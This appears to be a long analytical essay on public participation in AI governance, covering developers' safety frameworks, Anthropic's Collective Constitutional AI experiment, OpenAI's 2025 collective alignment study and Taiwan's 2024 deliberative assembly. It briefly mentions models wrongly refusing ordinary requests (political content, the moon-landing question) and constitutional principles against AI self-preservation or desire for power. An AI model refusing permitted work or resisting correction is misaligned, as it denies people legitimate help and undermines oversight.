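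But having a good reason to change a promise does not give a company the right to change it alone. An employee who had joined because of the pledge, or a legislator who had thought it made a law unnecessary, got an explanation but had no say in the change.

Legislation has begun to narrow this freedom. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law makes it riskier to ignore a rule, but a company that expects to break a rule can still weaken it first.

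### Expertise, speed and confidentiality

The usual reply is that safety decisions need people who understand the technology. The strong form of this reply holds that facts and values are hard to separate in practice. Weighing a risk against a benefit requires understanding both, and a panel that doesn't may demand a halt over a harmless test result or accept a dangerous one. Experts can brief the panel, but whoever writes the briefing can steer its decision. A bad decision harms the public that participation was supposed to protect.

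In a piece for Publix, a Berlin journalism centre, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann replies that good collective decisions about AI also need "value-based input", and that companies sometimes present their own choices as purely technical. Her reply is most convincing on risk tolerance, where experts have little to guide them. Stelling and colleagues suspect that the industry lacks mature methods for setting a risk tolerance, whereas it could readily borrow audit committees and security procedures from elsewhere.

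Speed is a harder problem, because a well-run deliberation may take months, while a release decision may take weeks and capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably. A developer that waited could also lose its lead to a less careful rival, which is Anthropic's reason for not promising to pause alone. In an emergency, such as an attack already in progress, it would not be sensible to convene a panel.

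Most safety decisions aren't emergencies, though, and companies write frameworks in advance so that they don't have to settle everything in the week of a launch. Outsiders could take part at that stage. Risk tolerance is particularly well suited to outside input because it goes out of date slowly. A threshold such as "gives a novice meaningful help" may need revising with every generation of models, but a limit on expected deaths per year means the same thing whatever the models can do. A legislature or a panel could review that limit once a year and leave the thresholds to specialists.

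Confidentiality is more justified for some information than for others. Detailed test results or a description of the gaps in a company's security could help an attacker, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. But xAI has published five steps through which AI could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon, and Meta has published threat scenarios for each catastrophe on its list, so companies can evidently describe dangers without giving instructions.

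People can decide what chance of disaster they would accept without seeing the instructions, but they need some assurance that the company's estimate of that chance is honest. Secrecy is most harmful here because they cannot check the estimate themselves. Outside evaluators with access to the confidential results could check it for them.

### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

Some people agree that companies shouldn't decide alone but see no need for panels and surveys. Democracies already have legislatures to make laws and agencies to carry them out, and voters can remove the politicians in charge, which they can't do with a panel of volunteers.

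Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives the fullest statement of a view like this. He opposes calls for more people to take part more deeply in more decisions about AI, and he has five objections:

- The calls have weak grounds, because AI does not create a need for legitimacy that participation would meet.
- They are redundant, since they overlap with existing forms of government.
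- Participation uses up a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own.
- It is morally short-sighted, so that popular oversights create new moral problems.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the calls.

Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. He is therefore not against democratic control, but he places more hope in agencies than in legislatures.

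Himmelreich's objection that the grounds for participation are weak has received the most detailed answer. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct it, participation is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It would be justified if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into systems of cooperation, but Himmelreich thinks that AI does none of these. In his view, a court that uses an algorithm was already coercive, and the pervasive effects come from the society around the technology.

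Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that this argument covers only one application at a time. They say that, across society, people have no choice but to live with AI, which is itself a kind of coercion. They also deny that anyone can separate the effects of a technology from those of the society that builds and uses it. They accept much of the rest of his case, including that involving everyone is neither practical nor desirable, and they want representative groups with legal powers instead.

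Their reply supports democratic control of some kind, since nobody can avoid AI, but it doesn't show that citizens should take part directly. People can't opt out of electricity or banking either, and most countries leave those to regulators. On the other hand, Himmelreich published his paper in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and his first objection fits catastrophic risks badly, because an epidemic that began with a model's help would have pervasive effects on any reading.

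Wielinga and Buijsman give a different reason for direct participation: people care about being heard. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after trying out and discussing other divisions, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may simply have discovered that the original division was the best available. A cynical company could also conclude from the experiment that discussions which change nothing are good for its reputation.

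Redundancy is Himmelreich's strongest objection where the government is doing its job. The US government is doing little of that job, according to The Business Times article, which criticises the Trump administration for being unwilling to regulate AI. Members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills, but the president has threatened to veto any he disagrees with. The European Union has passed the AI Act, but *From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* describes how the Act depends for much of its substance on technical standards and voluntary codes, and questions whether these can support democratic government. This partly supports Himmelreich, since it suggests that reformers should look at what happens after a parliament votes.

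A national government also answers only to its own voters, while a model released in California can harm people in Lagos. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) argues for democratic processes that companies and international bodies commission alongside government action, and others have proposed a global citizens' assembly. These could reach people whom no single legislature represents. But a company that commissions such a process can also cancel it, just as it can rewrite a rule it wrote for itself.

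In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions. They conclude that democratization may well have drawbacks, but that people should avoid dismissing it too early or for bad reasons.

Himmelreich argues persuasively against asking everyone about everything, but his argument does not defend the present arrangement, in which a company decides how much risk is acceptable without needing an agency or a panel to agree. On that point he is closer to the Business Times article, which says assessing society's risks is a job for elected officials, than to the developers.

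### OpenAI's principles of April 2026

At least one developer has accepted the critics' conclusion in principle. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that key decisions about AI must be reached through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". He wants to avoid a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems before it goes any further.

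This goes beyond what technology companies often mean by "democratization", which is that more people get to use the product. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* objects to that usage, arguing that democracy is about making decisions together fairly, which access alone doesn't provide. Altman promises both access and shared decisions.

He doesn't specify which decisions are key, which process would make them, or whether OpenAI would have to obey the result. The word "just" implies that the companies would keep some say, but he doesn't specify how much. Under the framework that SaferAI scored, OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risks, and there is no process for asking the public or a regulator how much risk is too much. The framework is a year older than the principles, so OpenAI could still bring it into line with them, for instance by publishing a proposed risk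 tolerance and naming an outside body that has to approve it.

Altman also reserves the right to revise the principles. He can imagine periods when OpenAI gives up some of its commitment to empowering people for the sake of resilience, and he promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change. Anthropic did roughly the same when it dropped its pledge to pause.

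## Public input on the rules that models follow

Developers have asked the public for detailed advice on only one kind of safety decision, the rules that models follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have each run a public-input exercise, a survey, vote or ranking task in which members of the public say how AI should behave. Both have published enough for outsiders to trace most of the steps from people's answers to the finished rules. In each case, the organisers made many choices when turning the answers into rules, and those choices had a large effect on the result.

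### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public input into technology, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. It built on Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic already used to train Claude. In this method, a model writes two answers to a prompt, and a model also picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." These choices guide further training. The principles are in plain English, so people who know nothing about machine learning can write them.

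Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults for *Collective Constitutional AI* to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. They could not match on race because their survey company did not track it. They also turned away anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the country. The sample is better described as representing Americans who already knew something about generative AI.

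The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used a version of Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Because pilot participants who started with a blank page had been confused about what to write, the organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement.

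Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person, so the average participant voted on only a small part of the list. (The published average of 34 votes per person is actually the number of votes per statement.) The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and statements that were too garbled to understand or that they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

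Most of this was routine, but deciding what is irrelevant is a judgement about the scope of the exercise. In 2023 a member of the public submitted "The AI should report illegal activity", and the organisers removed it because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. Two years later, when models could send emails and operate other software, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbade the model to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for instance by whistleblowing on its own initiative. That may well be the right rule, but a company had answered a question that the organisers had excluded from the public exercise.

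### Group-aware consensus

The organisers chose among the remaining statements using a score called group-aware consensus, which favours statements that every opinion group supports. If they had simply counted votes, the larger group would have won on every divisive subject. To identify the groups, Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, then divides the map into clusters. In this experiment it found two groups.

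For each group, the chance that a random member would agree with the statement is usually estimated as (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2). The added numbers prevent a few votes from counting as certainty. If only one member of a group has voted, and that person agreed, the estimate is 2/3 rather than 1. The score is the product of all the groups' estimates and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that 100 people in one group and 40 in the other vote on two statements:

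| | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 80 of 100 agree | 30 of 40 agree | 79% | 81/102 × 31/42 = 0.59 |
| Second statement | 100 of 100 agree | 12 of 40 agree | 80% | 101/102 × 13/42 = 0.31 |

A simple count puts the second statement slightly ahead, but its consensus score is only about half that of the first because most of the smaller group did not agree with it. Group size makes almost no difference to the score, so 40 people can block a statement that 100 people like.

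The formula protects minorities of opinion, which may not be the minorities people worry about. Disabled users, for example, benefit only if they vote alike and are numerous enough to form a cluster. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group, for privacy reasons, so nobody can tell from their analysis whether any such group disagreed with the result. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. Agreement of 85% in each group gives a score of about 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five, so scores from different exercises are hard to compare.

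The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the public's statements in order of consensus until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length and density because they were not going to adapt the training method to the new one. This set the cut-off at a consensus score of 0.723, a little above the median of 0.70.

Researchers then merged statements with much the same meaning and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Three people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by discussion. The finished document had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

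### The public's principles and Anthropic's

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives the public's list of rules and Anthropic's own list in full. About half of the concepts overlap. The public's list has more on objectivity and on being easy to understand, and it includes a rule that responses should be adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list did not mention. It also tends to describe good behaviour, while much of Anthropic's list describes behaviour to avoid.

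The public's list also lacks some of what Anthropic's covers. Four of Anthropic's principles are about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. None of the public's are specifically about this, which is perhaps unsurprising since Americans wrote them. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles concern dangers from AI itself, such as a desire for power, self-preservation or a threat to humanity. The public's list has only a handful of these, including principles against controlling or ruling humans and against "jealousy towards humans". This fits the idea that the public and the specialists notice different problems. Replacing Anthropic's list with the public's would have added a principle on disability but removed most of the principles on loss of control.

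A high bar for consensus also favours statements that are hard to object to. Under the public's constitution, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", or the one that is most "worthwhile" or most "acceptable". Two of the organisers' starting statements were much more pointed. One was that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the other was that it should protect free speech even when content might be harmful or offensive. Neither has a close counterpart among the 75 principles. A company already knows that people want a respectful chatbot, and would learn more by asking how they want it to handle subjects they disagree about.

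Huang and colleagues are more optimistic, taking the low level of disagreement as a sign that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. But they concede that people may agree on a principle in the abstract and disagree about how to apply it. They also did not ask participants what should happen when principles conflict. For example, one principle favours going along with the user's questions "without filter", and another rules out advice on unlawful acts. In the experiment, the model had to work out how to satisfy both.

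### What changed in the model

The organisers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. They then gave both models standard tests.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
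| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, by human raters | 6 points (± 9.1) | 8 points (± 9.2) |
| Harmlessness, by human raters | 0 points (± 8.9) | 22 points (± 8.9) |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The first three rows show no meaningful difference, so the public's principles did not make the model less capable. If they had, a company would have had an easy excuse to ignore them.

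The bias test asks questions that do not contain enough information for an answer, and checks whether the model fills the gap with a stereotype. The model with the public's constitution did this less on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, religion and disability. The drop was comparatively large for disability, where the public had added a principle of its own. These results are encouraging, but they rest on one training run per constitution, and critics have questioned how well such bias benchmarks capture the harm they are meant to measure.

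The harmlessness result leans slightly the other way. The scores use Elo, a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, a difference that would be hard for users to notice. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant and treat the models as equivalent overall. Their table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but in the text they treat the higher score as better.

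The model with the public's constitution gave answers less like the public's own, even though the constitution came from a representative sample. On a test of how closely a model's answers resemble those of Americans with various political views, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group, from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because people had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give a political opinion, whereas people answering a survey usually give one.

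The same emphasis on objectivity seems to have made the model more forthcoming on questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

None of these tests measures whether either model follows its constitution, and the organisers say they had no direct way of measuring this. So there is some evidence that the public's words changed the model's behaviour, but much less that they changed it as people intended.

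The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the experiment a success and says the process matters more than the model it produced. The organisers hoped that developers would build similar processes into their main models. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

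### OpenAI's ranking study

In May 2023 OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme of ten $100,000 grants for teams to try out democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The company said it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being. In early 2024 it set up a team to develop the grantees' ideas. By the next revision of its model rules, OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted to consider much broader public input in future, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

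A larger study followed in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best response is a matter of opinion, with four possible answers to each. OpenAI had used a model to write three of the answers, aiming to cover a range of realistic views, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of its existing models. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their choices. They had to be able to read English but could give their explanations in their native language. They did not have to read the Model Spec, which is long and in places technical.

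Asking participants to choose between answers avoids the main weakness of the Polis exercise. People can easily agree that a chatbot should be unbiased, but to choose between four answers about an election, they must decide what "unbiased" means. However, participants could react only to what OpenAI showed them, so they could not raise a subject the company had left out, whereas the person who wanted AI to report crimes had been able to do so on Polis.

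OpenAI then gave a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, the text of the Model Spec and told it to rank the same four answers by how well they followed it. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time.

### What 80% agreement means

Whether 80% is high depends on how often people would agree with the ranker by chance. The most natural way to compare two rankings is pair by pair. Four answers form six pairs, and a random ranking would, on average, put three of them in the same order as the ranker. By this measure, 80% agreement is a little under five pairs out of six. If the ranker orders the answers A, B, C, D and a participant orders them A, C, B, D, they disagree only about B and C, and the participant scores 83%.

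On this reading, the result is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, since (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. That is a good match for questions chosen because people differ on them, though less impressive than "80%" sounds. OpenAI mentions "pairwise preferences" in its list of limitations, which supports this reading, but does not explain the calculation. If it had counted only matching first choices, chance agreement would be 25%, and 80% would be far more impressive.

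It would also help to know how often participants agreed with each other. If two typical participants agreed on 75% of pairs, the ranker, at 80%, would agree with the average person more often than another member of the public would, and most of the remaining disagreement would come from differences between people that no single rule could resolve. If participants agreed on 95% of pairs, the ranker's 80% would mean that the Spec had missed something nearly everybody wanted.

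The ranker might also agree with people partly because it has learned what people like, whatever the Spec says. OpenAI had already trained the underlying model on data about human preferences, and it accepts that this probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. One way to check would be to give the ranker different rules, or none, and see whether agreement falls. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be very weak evidence about the Spec.

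Agreement also varied by topic, which the average does not show. It was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### From disagreements to new wording

OpenAI used two methods to turn these gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes and tested whether each would make the ranker agree more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as a preference for models that recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but nobody could read responses from a million people.

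The proposals then went to internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. The results that are described in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI consultancy's summary of the study, are as follows:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Clarifies the existing rule |
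| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work on safeguards |

OwnYourAI calls the first of these "one of the adopted changes", so there may have been others. The old wording already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording keeps that condition and makes clear that content about a specific politician, party or campaign is also allowed. The change would help people whose requests the model had wrongly refused, but OpenAI's position had not changed.

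On erotica, OpenAI had already intended to allow what a large share of participants wanted, but it then postponed that plan. Only the proposal on tailored political content would have required OpenAI to give up a position it held, and it refused. In the three cases, public input never led OpenAI to adopt a principle it had previously opposed.

OpenAI's general approach makes this outcome likely. The company distinguishes clarifications, where participants want what the Spec already intends, from changes of principle, where they want something else. It also ranks its rules by authority and says it is less likely to adopt proposed changes to higher-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules that neither users nor business customers can override are mostly prohibitions on things like catastrophic harm and breaking the law. Below them are defaults,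 such as tone, that a user can change by asking. The public therefore has most influence over settings that individual users could already change. LLMBase, a website that covers AI models, likewise concludes from the study that companies still largely determine the fundamental values.

This is somewhat reasonable, because the prohibitions exist where a mistake could hurt many people, and a thousand people ranking sample answers are not well placed to judge whether a safeguard against biological weapons is too strict. But it means that even a much larger study of this kind would have almost no effect on the most important rules.

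### After the study

OpenAI promised in August 2025 to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Model Spec. Even if later versions carry the new political sentence word for word, its effect on users also depends on OpenAI's usage policies. The Spec governs what the model does, while the usage policies govern what customers may do with it. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, guidance on those policies, bars customers from using its products to create campaign emails, texts and social media posts. It also bars individualised or segmented campaign messages, even when a human reviews them first. So OpenAI still refuses to allow tailored content, and campaign workers can make little use of the clarification. The study covered the Spec but not the usage policies.

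In a later revision, in December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that drew on expert guidance and developmental science, according to its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). In March 2026 the company described how it writes the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and organised exercises, but outsiders do not take part in approving them.

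Changing the Spec does not immediately change the models. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training takes time to catch up with revisions. It has published tests so that others can see how far the models diverge from the Spec. To find out whether the 2025 participants made a difference, someone would need to trace their preferences first into the Spec's wording and then into a released model's behaviour, and the second step is much harder.

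### Anthropic's interviews and its 2026 constitution

After 2023 Anthropic moved from asking people to write rules towards asking them about their lives. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. Anthropic described the method in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Claude asked a fixed list of questions, such as what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and followed up on the answers. It then sorted the conversations into categories.

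The largest group, 19%, wanted help doing better work. The most common worry was unreliability, which 27% mentioned, while 22% mentioned jobs and the economy. Another 22% worried about a loss of human autonomy, including AI that makes decisions without oversight. Such answers could help a developer decide what to work on. But nobody can turn "I want more time with my family" into a rule for a model without making most of the decisions themselves, and the interviews did not ask people to choose between rules.

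The participants had also already chosen to use Claude, and interviewing 80,000 users rather than 800 does not correct for this. In June Anthropic (2026) published a survey showing that attitudes to AI vary with how much people use it. YouGov had surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, including people who never use AI. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. The heaviest users also trusted AI companies more and were less inclined to slow AI development down.

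The survey covered questions about power that the interviews had left out. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, while 43% trusted independent experts. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices. Anthropic concluded that the companies building AI should not set its direction alone. It pointed to its own proposals for mandatory safety testing and government powers to block dangerous models, but did not claim that the survey had led to them.

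Anthropic says little about what the interviews changed, only that they inform its research on AI's effects on society and "help shape how we build Claude". This may be true, but it gives participants no way to find out which of their hopes or worries made a difference.

The interviews can't have had much influence on the most important change to Claude's rules in this period. In January 2026, only weeks after they took place, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution. Staff rewrote the rules, and the company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Its account of the drafting did not include a public vote like the one it had helped to run in 2023, which it used to train a model on the public's principles.

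### Are these exercises participation-washing?

Some of the companies' language leaves them open to the charge that these exercises are only for show. OpenAI opened its account of the 2025 study by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and later wrote that such exercises "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. But the thousand participants had little control. OpenAI chose the prompts, the answers and the ranker, and its staff decided what to adopt and turned down the participants' most ambitious known proposal.

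Both companies also asked the public only about how a chatbot should talk, not about how much risk is acceptable or whether a model should be released. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not cover organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm if it distracts people from those decisions or seems suitable for making them.

This candour is the best evidence against the charge that the companies only want good publicity, because a company with that aim would have little reason to give its critics arguments. The organisers of the 2023 experiment published the votes, the code and both constitutions, so outsiders can see that a quarter of Anthropic's principles concern dangers the public barely mentioned. OpenAI also released its data, the proposals it rejected and its reasons for rejecting them. It admits that a process with so many automated parts "may not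 offer enough legitimacy", and that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

OpenAI could easily have fixed that last omission. It had already recruited the participants, and could have sent them the proposed sentence on political content and asked whether it reflected their view. Without that step, the company is relying on a researcher's or a model's interpretation of what people wanted.

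OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content should be taken seriously. Participants judged one answer at a time. A message that explains a tax plan to a nurse in terms of her job looks helpful, and she might well rank it first. The danger appears only when someone sends ten million such messages, each built around the reader's fears, which no participant saw. Following the rankings anyway would have been careless. The refusal also doesn't look self-serving, since it restricts what OpenAI's customers can do with the product.

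The exercises differ in how well they stand up to the charge. OpenAI's study meets the standard for Consult on the participation spectrum, because the company listened and reported what it did with the answers. The 2023 experiment gave the public a great deal of power over a research model but very little over Claude, where the only known result is a single principle. An invitation to "pick rules for our AI Chatbot" could easily have led participants to expect more. The interviews are the weakest form of participation of the three, since Anthropic has not identified anything that changed because of them. They are reasonable user research, and the charge would apply only if the company presented them as a way to take part in its decisions. Anthropic comes close to this when it lists them among its efforts to gain "input from the public" on how to make the arrival of AI go well.

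No company has yet reported that public objections led it to change a rule it wanted to keep. Such a case would be much stronger evidence of public influence than any number of participants. A developer could make this more likely by committing in advance to adopt any change to a default that wins, say, 80% support in every opinion group, unless it publishes a specific safety reason for refusing.

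OpenAI could also give participants the information its own reviewers rely on. It says more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input, and Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants discuss the questions with each other, as Meta has done in its Community Forums. If participants had heard the case against mass political targeting, they might have rejected tailored messages themselves, and OpenAI would not have had to overrule them.

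## Citizens' assemblies and other deliberative panels

Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and discuss it, whereas the people who ranked answers for OpenAI worked alone and heard none. The members are chosen by lot and usually meet over several weekends to question experts and write recommendations. A deliberative poll involves more people for less time. Participants answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject for some hours, and then answer the same questionnaire again. The biggest exercises on AI so far, by Meta and the Taiwanese government, have been deliberative polls, though Taiwan called its event an assembly.

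### Selection by lot

Organisers invite a large number of people at random, by letter or text message. Most do not reply, and the organisers draw the panel from those who do.

A small panel drawn purely at random can easily miss a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, each seat has a 98% chance of going to someone outside it. A panel of 60 therefore has about a 30% chance (0.98 to the power 60) of including nobody from the group, and a 66% chance of including at most one member. On a panel of 447, the chance of including nobody from the group is about 1 in 8,000.

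Quotas fix this by reserving seats, but they have drawbacks. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a panel of 60 and only five of them belong to the group. If the organisers reserve one seat for it, each of the five has a 1-in-5 chance of selection, compared with about 1 in 17 for everyone else. The person selected may also feel obliged to speak for the whole group. Reserving three seats instead would give the group 5% of the votes, though it makes up only 2% of the population. Each extra quota also makes it harder to find a panel of 60 that meets them all, so organisers match the panel to the population on a few traits and leave the rest to chance. The people who choose those traits can therefore influence the result.

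Taiwan's assembly shows how much a panel can differ from the population even when it meets its quotas. In March 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one in 100. The organisers chose a sample from these to match the population on gender, age and place of residence, and 447 people took part. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has said they also mirrored the population on education and occupation.

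The official account, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, contradicts this. The organisers wanted about 54% of participants to need a computer or the internet for work, but 93% did. More than a third had a postgraduate degree, and only 12% had not been to college. Nobody came from Kinmen and Matsu, the Taiwanese islands closest to mainland China, so the analysts gave those islands' share to the other regions. The organisers also filled 12 of the 44 discussion groups entirely with people who worked in the digital sector.

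### From briefing to response

Organisers write briefing materials to teach the members about the subject. In Taiwan, these gave arguments for and against each proposal, and seven academics and other experts reviewed them. Bias is more likely to come from the choice of proposals than from the arguments. Three of the four topics in Taiwan began with "How should large platforms use AI to", which made it hard for members to argue that platforms should use less of it.

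Expert witnesses then answer questions. The seven reviewers also suggested which experts to invite, and eight experts spoke. Each group put forward two questions, according to Liu's (2024) case study of the event, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. With 44 groups, there were up to 88 questions for a single afternoon session, so somebody had to decide which to combine or drop.

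Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, where a facilitator keeps confident speakers from dominating. Taiwan used software developed at Stanford University that timed speakers and encouraged quiet ones. According to Tang, each table of ten could put forward only ideas that everyone there could live with. This protects people from a bare majority, but as Tang acknowledges, it also eliminates the most drastic proposals. If three people in ten wanted to halt the development of powerful AI, a rule like this would probably remove their view at every table, and the final report would not record it.

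In a full citizens' assembly, members next draft recommendations. Staff usually help, and they can soften a demand while editing its wording. A deliberative poll skips this step because the organisers have already written every proposal.

An assembly's results also depend on its voting rules, such as whether it requires a simple majority or 80%, and whether it votes on each item or on the whole package. In Taiwan, participants scored each proposal from 0 to 10, and the analysts counted 6 or above as support. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity (roughly, the reliability of what people read online), and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must therefore have agreed with both, although only one of them can have the primary responsibility. The ministry's summary includes the 85% figure for platforms but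 omits the figure for the government.

The last step is the sponsor's response. A sponsor's most useful promise is to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for each one it rejects. Without such a promise, it can take up the recommendations it likes and ignore the others. Taiwan's ministry said only that the participants' opinions could "serve as references" for the authorities.

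### Taiwan's assembly and the fraud law

Most participants supported nearly everything on the questionnaire before the discussion, which changed little. For example, support for large fines on platforms that misuse AI fell from about 90% to 85.5%. The exception was a proposal to make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. Support for it fell from 83%, the figure an ordinary poll would have reported, to 56%. Evidently many people liked the idea of transparency until they had considered this version of it.

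Tang claims that "We translated those ideas into law", citing the Digital Signature Act, which passed in May 2024, and an anti-fraud act, which the government proposed that month and which passed in July. Scam advertisements that impersonated people dropped by more than 94% within 12 months of the anti-fraud act taking effect.

The timing makes it hard to credit the assembly with the whole fraud act. The cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly, as part of an anti-fraud package (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The package also raised prison sentences and increased police surveillance powers (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*).

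The government had already adopted an anti-fraud programme in July 2022 and revised it in May 2023, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' report to parliament, *過勞的天平!正義如何伸張* (2023). *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a study by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, reports a record of more than 20,000 telephone and online fraud cases in 2023. Some kind of bill was therefore likely even without the assembly, though the assembly could still have influenced its contents.

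The table compares the bill's main duties for platforms with the closest results from the assembly. The descriptions of the duties come from the ministry's report and ECCT's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024).

| Duty in the bill | Closest result from the assembly |
|---|---|
| Verify and disclose who is advertising | None on advertisers; participants leaned towards anonymous digital IDs for users |
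| Disclose deepfakes of people in advertisements | 88% wanted platforms to detect and label posts with AI-generated content |
| Remove fraudulent advertisements or face heavy fines | 85.5% supported large fines for misuse of AI that harms information integrity |
| Appoint a legal representative in Taiwan | No proposal, but groups asked how to enforce penalties on foreign companies |

Deepfake labelling matches the published results well. Advertiser verification, which should make impersonation harder, has no counterpart in them. In a separate statement, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs lists digital signatures for advertisers among the subjects it consulted "hundreds of thousands of citizens" on. That number fits the 200,000 text messages better than the 447 participants, so the question may have appeared in the text-message survey. If so, the idea had support in a poll but didn't come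 out of the deliberation.

The ministry's report is also more cautious than Tang, saying that the opinions gathered from the public and AI companies will "correspond to" the draft law. Liu classes the event as "Involve" on the participation spectrum, and the only effects listed are changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. Most likely, the assembly gave the government evidence of public support for a bill it already wanted, and may have encouraged it to include the rule on deepfakes. A draft from before 23 March would settle the matter if it lacked provisions that were in the bill in May.

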